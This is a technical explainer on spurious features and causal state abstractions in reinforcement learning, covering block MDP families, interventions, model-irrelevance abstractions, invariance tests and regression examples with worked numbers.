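# Identifying spurious features from one training environment, and what several environments and interventions change

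## Environments, interventions and state abstractions

In machine learning, a spurious feature is an input that helps predict an outcome but doesn't cause it. For example, open umbrellas predict wet streets but don't make them wet. A system that relies on such an input can do well on its training data and then fail when the input no longer predicts the outcome. The obvious remedy is to drop the spurious inputs, but it is hard to tell which ones they are. When an input closely tracks a real cause, data from one setting may not show which of the two affects the outcome. Researchers therefore collect data from several settings, or change something on purpose and observe the effect.

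An environment is a single setting, such as one kitchen, hospital or camera position, with its own distribution of observations. Spurious features are also a problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent (a program or a robot) learns by acting and receiving rewards. Reinforcement learning and causal inference have different accounts of what an agent can safely ignore. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) combines them and uses terms from both fields.

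### Decision processes and hidden states

The standard model of an agent at work is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, writes it as a list of five things: a set X of states, a set A of actions, a reward function R, a transition function P and a discount factor γ. At each step the agent sees a state x and takes an action a. It receives the reward R(x, a), and the world moves to a new state x' with probability P(x' | x, a). "Markov" means that the present state and action settle this probability, so that the earlier history adds nothing. The agent's aim is to maximise the return, which is the sum of all its rewards with later ones counting for less:

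R_0 + γR_1 + γ²R_2 + γ³R_3 + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value in a state is the expected return from following it from that state. The distinction between reward and return matters because an input can be useless for predicting the reward at this step but essential for predicting the return.

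Zhang and colleagues use the example of a robot that has to wash the dishes in a kitchen. If the robot works from a camera, there are far too many possible images for it to learn about each one separately. But the task depends only on where the dishes are and how dirty they are.

Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, introduced the block Markov decision process for problems of this shape. It has a finite set S of hidden states, a finite set of actions, and a set X of observations that may be infinite. A transition function p(s' | s, a) moves the hidden state along. An emission function q(x | s) produces the observation, and the agent sees x but never s. So far this is a partially observable MDP, in which an observation may leave the hidden state in doubt. Du and colleagues remove the doubt by assumption: each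 observation can come from only one hidden state. The observations then fall into separate blocks, one for each hidden state, and there is a function f, the perfect decoder, that takes every observation to the state behind it. The transitions between observations become

P(x' | x, a) = q(x' | f(x')) · p(f(x') | f(x), a).

In words, the hidden state moves from f(x) to f(x'), and the new hidden state produces the observation x'. The current observation x enters the right-hand side only through f(x), so nothing else in the image, including the wallpaper, affects the next hidden state or observation.

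The block assumption holds for the dishwashing robot if every image shows all the dishes. It fails if a cupboard door can hide a dirty plate, because the same image then fits two different states. Du and colleagues give visual grid-worlds and imperfect sensors as examples the model covers, though a sensor qualifies only if its noise never makes two states give the same reading. They concede that the assumption looks severe, but argue that efficient learning requires it when the reward may depend on the hidden state in any way. The benefit, as the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, is that an agent with a good decoder faces an ordinary MDP with only as many states as there are hidden ones, however many images the camera can produce.

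Du and colleagues considered a single environment, but Zhang and colleagues needed many that differ only in how observations are produced. Each environment e has its own emission function q_e, while all share the same hidden states, actions, transitions and rewards. Such a set is called a block MDP family. Kitchens with the same dishes and different wallpaper are an example. For a single decoder to work in all of them, the block assumption must hold across the whole family. If the same image can occur in two kitchens, it must come from the same arrangement of dishes in both.

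The definition alone does not make learning possible. If the images from each kitchen had nothing in common with those from any other, experience in the old kitchens would not help in a new one. Zhang and colleagues note that the problem can become arbitrarily hard in this way, so they focus on emission functions that overlap in some structured way. In the simplest case, the observation is the hidden state s paired with noise η, x = (s, η), and the decoder must keep s and discard η.

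Lyle also considers a relaxed version in which the noise η can depend on its own past and on the hidden state, in ways that differ between environments, as long as it never affects the hidden state. For example, steam builds up on the kitchen window as the robot rinses plates, and it lingers without affecting the dishes. The steam may predict very well how much washing the robot has done, but a robot that learned to rely on the window instead of the sink would do badly in a kitchen with better ventilation. In Lyle's own, more extreme example, the spurious part of the observation may be a copy of the hidden state one step earlier.

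### Causes and interventions

That steam does nothing to the dishes is a causal claim, and a table of correlations has no way to express it. A structural causal model does. Lyle takes the definition from Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose work shaped much of modern causal inference. The model has a set of variables inside the system, a set of random influences from outside with some probability distribution, and one function for each inside variable, which computes its value from certain other variables and the outside influences. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, work mostly with the linear case, where every variable has an equation of the form

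X_j = Σ_k β_jk X_k + ε_j.

Here ε_j is the random part, or noise, of X_j. The parents of X_j are the variables X_k whose coefficients β_jk are not zero. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives the causal graph, and the usual theory requires that no path of arrows lead back to its starting point. The ancestors of a variable are the variables from which a path of arrows leads to it. For example, dirt on a plate is a parent of the reward for scrubbing it, and the dinner that dirtied the plate is an ancestor of that reward.

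In a decision process, the variables at one step affect the reward at that step and the variables at the next. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with CartPole, a standard test problem in which the agent pushes a cart back and forth to keep a pole balanced on it. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the current reward. But their velocities determine where the cart and pole will be a moment later, so an agent that ignored the velocities could not predict its return. The agent therefore needs all the causal ancestors of the reward, which are the variables that affect present or future reward, directly or through other variables. An observed variable that is not a causal ancestor of the reward is spurious, however well it predicts the reward.

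An agent that observes events in sequence can find such arrows more easily. Lyle remarks that it can observe rain coming before people open their umbrellas, whereas a system that learns from snapshots learns only that rain and umbrellas go together. She adds that the order of events removes many of the ambiguities but not all. The parts of the next observation must also be independent of one another given the whole current observation. Lyle's counterexample is a pair of variables that the same coin flip sets at every step. This process is a valid MDP, but no graph over the two variables accounts for their agreement, because the coin is missing from it.

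An intervention changes how one variable gets its value and leaves the equations of the other variables unchanged.

A do-intervention, written do(X_j = a), sets the variable X_j to a chosen value a regardless of its usual causes. In the linear model, this means setting every coefficient β_jk in the equation for X_j to zero and replacing the noise ε_j with a, which removes all the arrows into X_j. For example, wiping the kitchen window dry at every step is the intervention do(steam = 0).

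A noise intervention changes only the random part of a variable's equation, without changing the coefficients or the arrows. Peters and colleagues allow it to either multiply ε_j by a factor or add a shift to it. For example, a draughty window frame makes the steam come and go more erratically, although rinsing still produces it. A noise intervention is one kind of soft intervention, which disturbs a variable without fixing its value.

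Peters and colleagues also define a simultaneous noise intervention, which disturbs many variables at once. It is meant for experiments that cannot target variables precisely, such as those that knock out one gene and accidentally affect others.

Interventions connect the causal model to environments. For Peters and colleagues, a new environment may come from a careful experiment or from changes that nobody controlled or traced to particular variables, as long as the changes did not act on the target variable itself. Their identifiability theorem covers which interventions are enough to identify the target's parents. Lyle makes the stricter assumption that each environment corresponds to a do-intervention or soft intervention on a single observed variable.

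Holding a variable fixed throughout an episode fits a block MDP family only if the variable is spurious. Fixing the angle of a robot's joint, for example, changes the dynamics that all the environments were supposed to share, and therefore the returns that the agent is trying to predict. Intervening on the joint only at the start of the episode avoids this, but yields just one transition in which the joint has the chosen value. Lyle compromises by allowing interventions on causal ancestors of the reward during training, where they may be informative, and assuming that the test environments contain interventions only on spurious variables.

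### What an agent may ignore

Reinforcement learning researchers came to the question of irrelevant inputs for a different reason, to save effort. A state abstraction is a map φ that takes each state to a simpler one, merging all states with the same image under φ. It is difficult to merge states without spoiling the decision problem. Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman classified the existing proposals in 2006, and the strictest kind on their list is the model-irrelevance abstraction. A map φ is a model-irrelevance abstraction if any two states x1 and x2 with φ(x1) = φ(x2) satisfy two conditions for every action a.

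- Equal rewards: R(x1, a) = R(x2, a).
- Equal transitions between groups: for every group G of merged states, Σ_{x' in G} P(x' | x1, a) = Σ_{x' in G} P(x' | x2, a).

The sum over G allows φ to merge states that never lead to the same next state. Take two images of the same dirty plate, one in front of blue wallpaper and the other in front of striped, and suppose that scrubbing cleans the plate with probability 0.8. The wallpaper stays as it is, so the two images never lead to the same next image, and they could not be merged if the definition compared single images. But φ also merges "clean plate, blue" with "clean plate, striped", and the probability of reaching that group is 0.8 from either starting image. The probability of staying in the group of dirty plates is 0.2 from either. The rewards are also equal, so the robot may ignore the wallpaper.

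If scrubbing a clean plate earns nothing, however, a map that merged clean plates with dirty ones would break the condition on rewards. If the reward depends only on what happens to the plate now in the sink, a map that ignored how much soap was left could meet that condition. It would still break the condition on transitions, because a robot with no soap will soon be leaving plates dirty. The same is true of a map that ignores the velocities in CartPole.

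The same idea is also called bisimulation, a term from the study of when two processes behave alike. In 2003, Robert Givan, Thomas Dean and Matthew Greig defined two states of an MDP as bisimilar if they have the same expected reward and the same probability of moving to each group of bisimilar states. Zhang and colleagues point out that the model-irrelevance abstraction is a bisimulation relation by this definition. Earlier, in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Dean and Givan (1997) gave an algorithm that finds a smallest reduced MDP of this general type and showed that the reduced MDP's solution can be used for the original problem.

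Looser state abstractions merge more states. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman restate the five kinds from the 2006 classification. From strictest to loosest, they preserve rewards and transitions (the model-irrelevance abstraction), the values of all policies, the optimal values, the best action and its value, and the best action alone. An optimal policy for the merged problem is also optimal for the original under every kind except the last. In their small grid-world example, an abstraction that preserved only the best action could discard all but one coordinate, but standard planning on the merged states gave a suboptimal policy.

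The strict version suits work across environments because rewards and transitions between hidden states are exactly what the members of a block MDP family share. But the definition only allows an agent to merge states that meet its conditions and does not require it to. A map that merges nothing trivially satisfies both conditions, and so does a map that keeps the wallpaper along with the dishes. Within one MDP this only wastes effort, but a definition for a whole family of environments has to be stricter.

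### The three-variable example

A very small model is enough to show most of the difficulties. Let x1 and x2 be independent standard normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The remaining two equations are

x3 = x2 + δ, where δ is normal noise with mean 0 and variance 0.0203,

R = x1 + x2 + ε, where ε is standard normal noise.

The noise terms δ and ε are independent of each other and of x1 and x2. The variance of δ gives x2 and x3 a correlation of 0.99, so x3 is like the reading of a good gauge attached to x2. The parents of the reward R are x1 and x2. The only arrow at x3 comes in from x2, so x3 is a spurious variable even though it almost duplicates a real cause.

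The model covers a single time step and has no actions, so it is not a full decision process. The reward's only ancestors are its two parents. The model also leaves out the order of events, which a real agent could use. Lyle studies a similar system that runs over time, in which x1 and x2 each follow a random walk, x3 is the previous value of x2 plus noise, and the reward is a linear function of x1 and x2.

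Under do(x2 = 2), the equation for x3 still holds, so the gauge reading x3 lands close to 2, and the reward shifts as well. Intervening on x2 therefore does not separate it from x3. Under do(x3 = 2), the gauge's needle is forced to 2, while x2 and R keep their usual distributions. A noise intervention on x3 lies between these two cases. Increasing the variance of δ makes x3 follow x2 more loosely and again leaves the reward unaffected.

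## Deciding which inputs must be removed

In a single kitchen, even the identity map, which merges nothing, is a model-irrelevance abstraction. Lyle points out that sets of variables larger than the causal ancestors of the reward can also qualify in any one environment. However, such a set must also contain the parents of every variable in it. Suppose the robot keeps the dishes and the steam on the window but drops the outdoor temperature, which affects how fast the steam clears. It then groups observations that have the same dishes and steam but come from days with different temperatures. The window is more likely to be steamed a moment later on the colder day, so the transition condition fails. Keeping the temperature as well satisfies the condition.

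An abstraction for the whole family must also describe transitions correctly in a second kitchen, where a good extractor fan makes the steam behave differently.

### A definition for the whole family

Lyle extends the definition by comparing observations across environments. Let x1 be an observation from environment e1 and x2 an observation from environment e2, where e1 and e2 may be the same. A map φ is a model-irrelevance abstraction over the family if, whenever φ(x1) = φ(x2), two conditions hold for every action a.

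- Equal rewards: R(x1, a) = R(x2, a).
- Equal transitions between groups: for every group G of merged observations, Σ_{x' in G} P_e1(x' | x1, a) = Σ_{x' in G} P_e2(x' | x2, a).

The clause "whenever φ(x1) = φ(x2)" applies to both conditions. The thesis omits it from the formula for the rewards, clearly by mistake, because the formula read literally would require every observation in every environment to have the same reward. Tomar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) include the clause in their definition for a single environment in *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

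Zhang and colleagues suggest picturing all the environments as one "super-MDP" that contains the states of every kitchen but no transitions between kitchens. If each state is labeled with its kitchen, the family-wide definition is the ordinary definition applied to the super-MDP.

Even the identity map can fail, because the observations x1 and x2 can be the same image seen in two different kitchens. Suppose that scrubbing cleans a dirty plate with probability 0.8 in both kitchens. A steamed window stays steamed at the next step with probability 0.9 in the first kitchen and 0.3 in the second, whatever happens to the plate. If the image shows a dirty plate in front of a steamed window, then under the identity map the probability of moving to "clean plate, steamed window" is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 in the first kitchen and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 in the second, which breaks the transition condition. If φ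 ignores the window, the probability of moving to "clean plate" is 0.8 in both.

### Why keeping the ancestors is enough

The main positive result is that an agent can keep the causal ancestors of the reward and drop everything else. Zhang and colleagues prove this for each environment separately, and Lyle restates it for the family-wide definition. The theorem assumes that the observation is a list of variables whose next values are independent of one another given the current observation and action. It also assumes that each environment intervenes on a single variable that is not an ancestor of the reward. Let S be the set of observed ancestors and [x]_S their values in the observation x. Then the map φ(x) = [x]_S is a model-irrelevance abstraction over the family.

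The condition on rewards holds because the reward's parents are among its ancestors, so R(x, a) depends on x only through [x]_S. Two observations with the same ancestor values therefore have the same reward for any given action.

The condition on transitions holds because S is closed under taking parents: a parent of an ancestor is itself an ancestor. The next values of the variables in S therefore depend only on the current values of the variables in S and on the action. Write f([x']_S | [x]_S, a) for their distribution, and [x']_rest for the next values of all the other variables. By the independence assumption, the transition probability splits into two factors:

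P_e(x' | x, a) = f([x']_S | [x]_S, a) · P_e([x']_rest | x, a).

The second factor may depend on the environment and on everything in the current observation. But a group G contains all the observations x' that have some particular ancestor values g, whatever the values of the other variables. Summing over G therefore means summing the second factor over all its possible values, which gives 1. What remains is

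Σ_{x' in G} P_e(x' | x, a) = f(g | [x]_S, a).

The right-hand side contains no spurious variable. It also has no subscript e, because no environment intervenes on an ancestor. Two merged observations have the same [x]_S, so they have the same probability of moving to each group, even if they come from different environments.

This last step fails if any environment intervenes on an ancestor, because f then differs between environments. Zhang and colleagues note that the statistical method of Peters and colleagues would still find the right variables.

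Lyle proves the theorem with a more general argument that also covers images. In any block MDP family, the decoder is a family-wide abstraction because the noise probabilities sum to 1, as those of the spurious variables did above. She then shows that the ancestors' values can serve as the hidden state. A suitable abstraction therefore always exists in such a family, though finding it from data is harder.

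### CartPole and the choice of reward

CartPole shows what goes wrong if an agent keeps only the reward's parents. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the documentation for a widely used version of the problem, lists four observed variables: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent earns +1 for every step, including the last. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. Position and angle therefore matter in this version because they determine whether the rewards continue.

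Suppose two states both have the cart at the centre and the pole tilted by 11 degrees. In the first, the pole is swinging outward fast enough to pass 12 degrees by the next step, while in the second it is swinging back towards the vertical. A map that keeps only position and angle merges these states. Both earn +1 now, but the probability that the pole is past 12 degrees at the next step is 1 in the first and 0 in the second, so the map breaks the transition condition. The first state also has a return of only 1, while a good controller starting from the second could balance the pole for hundreds of steps and, with γ = 0.9, collect a return close to 10.

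Once the two velocities are included, the next values of all four variables depend only on their current values and the push. All four variables are therefore needed, and CartPole has no spurious features unless someone adds an input such as the background colour.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) base a practical method on collecting ancestors in this way in *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*. They first look for the variables that affect the reward, then add every variable that influences those through the dynamics. They contrast this with an earlier approach that keeps the variables that the agent's actions can change and those that alter what the actions do. They object that a self-driving car using the earlier approach would ignore traffic lights, because nothing the car does affects them. The ancestor rule keeps a traffic light if the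 car loses reward for driving through on red, because the light is then an ancestor of the reward.

The earlier approach has an advantage, though. Its source, *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022), points out that an abstraction built from the reward's ancestors carries over only to tasks whose rewards depend on some or all of those ancestors. For example, a robot that learned to open door A with such an abstraction would have no representation of door B. A block MDP family avoids this problem because all its members share one reward function. But whether a variable is spurious depends on the reward, so a robot given a new task has to decide again which variables to drop.

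### When a spurious variable can stay

The family-wide definition does not in general require an abstraction to remove every spurious variable, although Lyle writes that under it an abstraction "must remove all spurious variables from the input". The steam did have to be removed in the example of the two kitchens. But the definition constrains only observations that φ merges, and it can fail to require the removal of a spurious variable in two ways.

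The first is that the environments never share a value of the variable. Suppose every kitchen has its own wallpaper colour, and φ keeps the colour along with the dishes. Then φ never merges observations from different kitchens, so the cross-environment part of the definition holds vacuously. Within each kitchen the colour is constant, so keeping it causes no problem there. φ therefore satisfies the definition, but the robot has to learn a separate problem for each colour and has no guidance in a kitchen with a new colour.

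Keeping one variable of this kind also prevents the cross-environment condition from ruling out any other variable. If φ keeps both the colour and the steam, no observation from the first kitchen ever matches one from the second, so the condition does not detect that steam behaves differently in the two. The environments must therefore share combinations of values of all the variables φ keeps, not just values of each variable separately. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues append an environment identifier to the observation. A map that kept this identifier would satisfy the cross-environment condition whatever else it kept.

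Statistical work on invariance has the same gap. It calls a set of variables invariant if the target has the same conditional distribution given those variables in every environment. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) makes this precise by requiring a single conditional distribution that fits all the environments. If the environments share no values of the variables, such a distribution always exists, because it can use each environment's own conditional distribution for the values that occur there. Patel (2026) therefore remarks in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that invariance is meaningful only for values that can occur in all the environments being compared.

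A map can also keep a spurious variable that behaves the same way in every training environment. For example, if every training kitchen has a wall clock that runs at the same rate, a map that keeps the dishes and the clock satisfies both conditions, even when the clocks show the same times. The map still works in new kitchens with working clocks, but it mispredicts the next observation in a kitchen where the clock has stopped. The extreme case is a variable that never changes during training.

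Patel shows how common such surplus variables are when the only task is to predict a target. Under two conditions on the environments, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the target's parents and none of its descendants. The parents alone are the smallest invariant set, but any number of other non-descendants can be added. In Patel's simulations with eight variables and 1,000 samples, the larger sets passed as predicted.

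In the three-variable example, x3 is not a descendant of the reward, so the set {x1, x2, x3} is invariant however much the environments disturb x3. Including x3 does not change the distribution of R given x1 and x2, so a test on the reward alone would never exclude x3 from this set.

The condition on transitions is stricter, because an abstraction has to predict the next values of whatever it keeps. In Lyle's version of the system, which runs over time, the next x3 is the current x2 plus noise. Suppose the variance of that noise is 0.0203 in one environment and 1 in another. The same current values of x1, x2 and x3 then lead to different distributions of the next x3, so the map that keeps all three variables fails. x3 is excluded because its own behaviour changes between environments, even though the reward never depended on it.

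The claim that every spurious variable must be removed therefore needs an extra requirement. There are two candidates, and the first concerns the environments. For every map that keeps a spurious variable, there must be two environments with observations that the map puts in the same group but that lead to different distributions over its groups. This means the two environments must share some of the values the map keeps, but behave differently at those values.

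The other candidate is to require the coarsest abstraction that satisfies the definition. This abstraction merges any two observations that at least one valid map merges. The map that keeps only the ancestors is valid, so the coarsest abstraction ignores every spurious variable, including the wallpaper colour and the clock.

The coarsest abstraction may also merge more states than any selection of variables could. The set of ancestors, which Wang and colleagues call the minimal abstraction, is minimal only among maps that keep or drop whole variables. Suppose the reward is x² and x follows a random walk whose steps are equally likely to go up or down. The values 3 and −3 then give the same reward and have the same chances of reaching each later distance from zero. The coarsest abstraction therefore keeps only the absolute value of x, while the ancestor map also keeps its sign.

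Requiring a coarse map is risky when the agent knows only its training environments. If the soap never ran low in any training kitchen, a map that ignores the soap fits all the robot's observations, and the preference for merging favours that map. Walsh and colleagues' algorithm for carrying abstractions from one set of MDPs to another is more cautious and keeps any feature that was relevant in at least one source problem. They warn that these features may still not be enough when there are few source problems or the new problem is unusual.

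Some statisticians prefer to keep certain predictors that do not cause the target. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019) introduces the "stable blanket" of a target. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) describes it as the smallest set of predictors, among those the interventions do not affect, that retains the information needed for stable prediction. It contains the target's parents and may also contain an effect of the target that no environment disturbs. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) argues that predicting from the stable blanket is never worse than predicting from the parents alone, although the parents can do better under some measures of success.

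An agent in a block MDP family has less reason to keep such extra predictors. Once it knows the ancestors' current values, the rest of the observation gives no more information about future rewards. The extra predictors would be useful if the agent measured some ancestors badly or could not see them, but the block assumption rules out both cases.

### Maps that are only approximately invariant

A map φ learned from images turns each observation into a list of numbers, its features, and will rarely remove a spurious input completely. The agent also learns a model T that predicts the next features from the current ones. Assuming deterministic environments and a fixed policy, Lyle bounds the damage from incomplete removal in terms of three quantities.

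- δ is the largest error that T makes in the training environment.
- L measures how smooth the true dynamics are. If two observations have features a distance d apart, the features of their successors are at most L·d apart, even if the observations come from different environments.
- W is the 1-Wasserstein distance between the features that the agent encounters in training and those it encounters in the test environment. It is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move the first distribution to turn it into the second.

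The theorem says that the model's average error in the test environment is at most

δ + 2·L·W.

The proof pairs each test observation x with a training observation y so that the average distance between their features is W. For each pair, the model's predictions differ by at most L times the distance between the features, and so do the true successors. The prediction for y is wrong by at most δ. Adding these three limits and averaging over the pairs gives the bound.

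The first of these steps assumes that the learned model T is as smooth as the true dynamics, but the theorem does not state this assumption. A neural network can fit all the training observations closely and still behave erratically between them. If T has its own, larger smoothness constant L_T, the same argument gives δ + (L + L_T)·W.

Suppose δ = 0.05, and L = 1.2 for both the dynamics and the model. The test environment differs only in being 2 units brighter throughout. If φ ignores brightness, W is 0 and the average error is at most 0.05. If brightness enters one feature with a weight of 0.05, every test observation shifts by 0.1 and the bound is 0.05 + 2 × 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.29. With a weight of 1, the bound is 4.85. The guarantee therefore weakens gradually as the weight on the spurious input grows, and a small weight does limited harm if the input also changes little.

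However, W also grows when the agent visits different hidden states in the test environment, for example because the new kitchen has dirtier dishes. A large W therefore doesn't prove that φ has kept something spurious. The agent also can't calculate W until it has data from the test environment.

A small model error also does not show that the map is useful. Zhang and colleagues say their version of the bound holds for any learned abstraction, but a map that sends every observation to the same point allows perfect prediction of the next features, with δ = 0 and W = 0, and gives the agent no information about the dishes. The condition on rewards excludes such a map unless all rewards are equal.

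For this reason their second bound, on the value of a policy, also counts errors in predicting the reward. Let J_R be the largest error in the reward, J_D the largest Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next features, and L now a measure of how smoothly the policy's value varies with the features. The estimated value of an action then differs from its true value by at most

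(J_R + γ·L·J_D) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the errors by ten, so J_R = 0.01, J_D = 0.02 and L = 1 allow an error of up to 0.28. J_R and J_D are the largest errors over all observations, including those from test environments. An agent can measure its errors only on the observations it has, and a map that relies on brightness may have very small errors on all of them.

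## Checking what one environment can show

Data from one kitchen may be enough for a robot to tell some spurious variables from causes. Lyle correctly writes that this is not possible in general, particularly when a spurious variable correlates strongly with a causal one, but that statement covers three situations that need different remedies. If the spurious variable is a near copy of a cause, more data from the same kitchen will eventually give it the right weight. If it is an exact copy, no amount of data from that kitchen will. If it carries information about the reward that the measured causes lack, more data will only make a learner rely on it more confidently.

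In the three-variable example, the reward is R = x1 + x2 + ε and the gauge reading is x3 = x2 + δ. Small changes to this example produce all three situations. An analyst predicts R by linear regression, with weights b1, b2 and b3 that minimize the average squared error.

### A near copy of a cause

Suppose the analyst measures all three variables exactly. Once x1 and x2 are in the regression, x3 adds nothing, so the best weights are 1, 1 and 0. The estimates approach these values as the sample grows, but they do so slowly. With n independent samples, the variance of the estimated weight on x3 is approximately

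Var(b3) = σ² / (n · Var(x3)) × 1 / (1 − ρ²),

where σ² is the variance of ε and ρ = 0.99 is the correlation between x2 and x3. Statisticians call the last factor the variance inflation factor. It equals 1 when the two inputs are uncorrelated, and here it is 1 / (1 − 0.9801), or about 50. With 1,000 samples the variance is therefore 50.3 / (1,000 × 1.0203) = 0.049, which gives a standard error of 0.22. Without the correlation, the standard error would be 0.03.

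In the formula, Var(x3) · (1 − ρ²) is 0.0203, the variance of δ. The regression can estimate the coefficient on x3 only from the part of x3 that x2 does not determine, and that part has a standard deviation of only 0.14.

Suppose the gauge jams at 10 when the system is deployed. The reward is unaffected, but the prediction includes 10 · b3, so it is typically off by about 2.2. To reduce the standard error of b3 to 0.01, and the typical prediction error to 0.1, the analyst would need 1 / (0.0203 × 0.01²), or about 490,000 samples.

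Testing on fresh data from the same environment would not reveal the problem. The regression estimates the sum b2 + b3 well, so an error in one weight comes with a nearly opposite error in the other. A model with weights 1, 0.78 and 0.22 has a mean squared error of 1.001 in the original environment, compared with 1 for the true weights. Even a model that uses x3 in place of x2 has an error of only 1.020 there, but its error rises to 102 when the gauge jams at 10.

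The standard errors are more informative than the accuracy. With 1,000 samples, the weight on x2 also has a standard error of about 0.22, so its true value of 1 is more than four standard errors from zero. The analyst can therefore reject the hypothesis that all the weight is on the gauge, but not the hypothesis that a fifth of it is. With 100 samples, the standard error is 0.7, and the analyst can't reject either hypothesis.

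### An exact copy

As the variance of δ shrinks to zero, the variance inflation factor grows without limit. When x3 equals x2 in every sample, all pairs of weights with b2 + b3 = 1 make the same predictions, so they fit the data equally well. Which pair is learned then depends on the learning procedure.

Many procedures add a small penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which leads to a weight of one half on each. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, gives the same result if the weights start at zero. If the gauge then jams at 10, the prediction is too high by 5 on average.

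The units of measurement can also matter. Suppose the gauge uses smaller units, so that its reading is 10 · x2. Gradient descent from zero changes each weight in proportion to the size of its input and ends with 1/101 on x2 and 10/101 on the reading. The gauge now contributes 99% of the estimate of x2, although its units have nothing to do with what causes the reward. If the gauge were only a near copy of x2, the least-squares solution would be unique, and the units would affect only how long training takes.

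Exact copies are common in games and simulators. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent trained on levels where the coin is always at the far right earns the same reward for reaching the coin as for going right. A variable that never changes, such as the wallpaper in a single kitchen, is a similar case, because a regression cannot separate its effect from the constant term. A representation that Lyle trained on a simulated robot with a single background colour apparently kept information about the background.

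### A spurious variable that improves the prediction

Real sensors are noisy, so suppose the analyst observes x2 only through a measurement z = x2 + ν, where ν is independent noise with variance 0.1. The gauge follows x2 with a noise variance of 0.0203, so it measures the cause more accurately than z does.

The best way to combine the two is to weight each by its precision, which is 1 divided by its noise variance. The precision is 10 for z and 49.3 for x3. The distribution of x2, which has variance 1, adds 1 more, for a total of 60.3. So the best weights are 10/60.3 = 0.17 on the measured cause and 49.3/60.3 = 0.82 on the gauge. More data brings the estimated weights closer to these values. With these weights, the prediction is too high by 8.2 on average when the gauge jams at 10.

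Relying on the gauge is correct within the training environment because it reduces the mean squared error from 1.091 to 1.017. Any method that only minimizes error will therefore use the gauge. The block assumption excludes this case, but many sensors violate that assumption.

If the copy is exact, any noise on the measured cause moves all the weight to the copy. Lyle uses this to make a test harder in a version of CartPole. She adds spurious inputs that are multiples of the true state and puts Gaussian noise only on the true state, which gives the agent an incentive to use the spurious inputs.

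The same happens when the spurious variable is an effect of the target. Suppose the analyst again measures x1 and x2 exactly, but x3 is a display that shows the reward with a little noise, x3 = R + δ. The best weights are then 0.98 on the display and 0.02 on each of the two causes. The mean squared error falls from 1 to 0.02 because the display also reflects the random part ε, which the causes cannot predict. If the display sticks at 10, the prediction is too high by 9.8 on average.

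A hidden common cause can also make a spurious variable useful for prediction. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) gives an example with black-and-white images and a binary behaviour T. A hidden coin toss H1 adds a vertical bar to the image and makes T more likely. A second toss adds a horizontal bar, and this bar itself makes T more likely. The two bars are equally correlated with T, and together they predict it better than either does alone. But adding a vertical bar to an image does not affect T, because it does not change H1.

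Observation still reduces the number of experiments needed. Chalupka and colleagues group images that predict T with the same probability into observational classes. They prove that, for almost all distributions of this form, images in the same observational class also have the same causal effect on T, so one experiment per class is enough.

Suppose T has a baseline probability of 0.1, H1 adds 0.3 and a horizontal bar adds 0.4. The images fall into four observational classes, in which T has probability 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. If an experimenter chooses the image, H1 remains a fair coin toss, so T has probability 0.25 without a horizontal bar and 0.65 with one. Four experiments would show that the four classes have only two different effects. The words "almost all" exclude coincidences. If H1 and the horizontal bar each added exactly 0.4, images with only a vertical bar would share an observational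 class with images with only a horizontal bar, even though their effects differ.

*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) argues that observational data alone cannot distinguish a predictive shortcut from a causal relationship, and that more data, better architectures and standard regularization do not help. This is right for an exact copy, and for the vertical bar if H1 stays hidden. It is too strong for a near copy when the analyst measures all the causes, because the weight on the copy then goes to zero with enough data.

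### Why every subset can pass as invariant

Peters and colleagues look for causes by testing for invariance. In the linear case, a set of inputs passes if one formula predicts the target in every environment, with errors that are independent of the inputs and have the same distribution in each environment. They point out that with purely observational data, all the environments are identical. If the variables are also jointly Gaussian, as in the three-variable example, every subset of inputs passes.

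This follows from a special property of Gaussian variables. Regression always leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the inputs in the formula. For jointly Gaussian variables, uncorrelated also means independent, so the errors meet the second requirement automatically. The eight possible subsets in the example give these results:

| Inputs in the set | Best weights | Variance of the errors |
|---|---|---|
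| none | none | 3.00 |
| x1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| x2 | 1 | 2.00 |
| x3 | 0.98 | 2.02 |
| x1, x2 | 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| x1, x3 | 1, 0.98 | 1.02 |
| x2, x3 | 1, 0 | 2.00 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 1, 1, 0 | 1.00 |

Some of these sets predict much better than others, but the invariance test doesn't compare their accuracy. Peters and colleagues identify a variable as a cause only if it belongs to every set that passes. The empty set passes here, so they would identify no causes, which is uninformative but avoids a false claim.

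Regression finds the zero weight on x3 from the same data. But to conclude from the weights that x1 and x2 are the parents of R, the analyst must also assume that no input is an effect of the reward and that no hidden variable influences both the inputs and the reward. The display and the vertical bar show what happens without these assumptions. Peters and colleagues cite earlier work that recovers a complete causal graph from observational data under other assumptions: that the noise is not Gaussian, that the equations are nonlinear, or that all the noise terms have the same variance.

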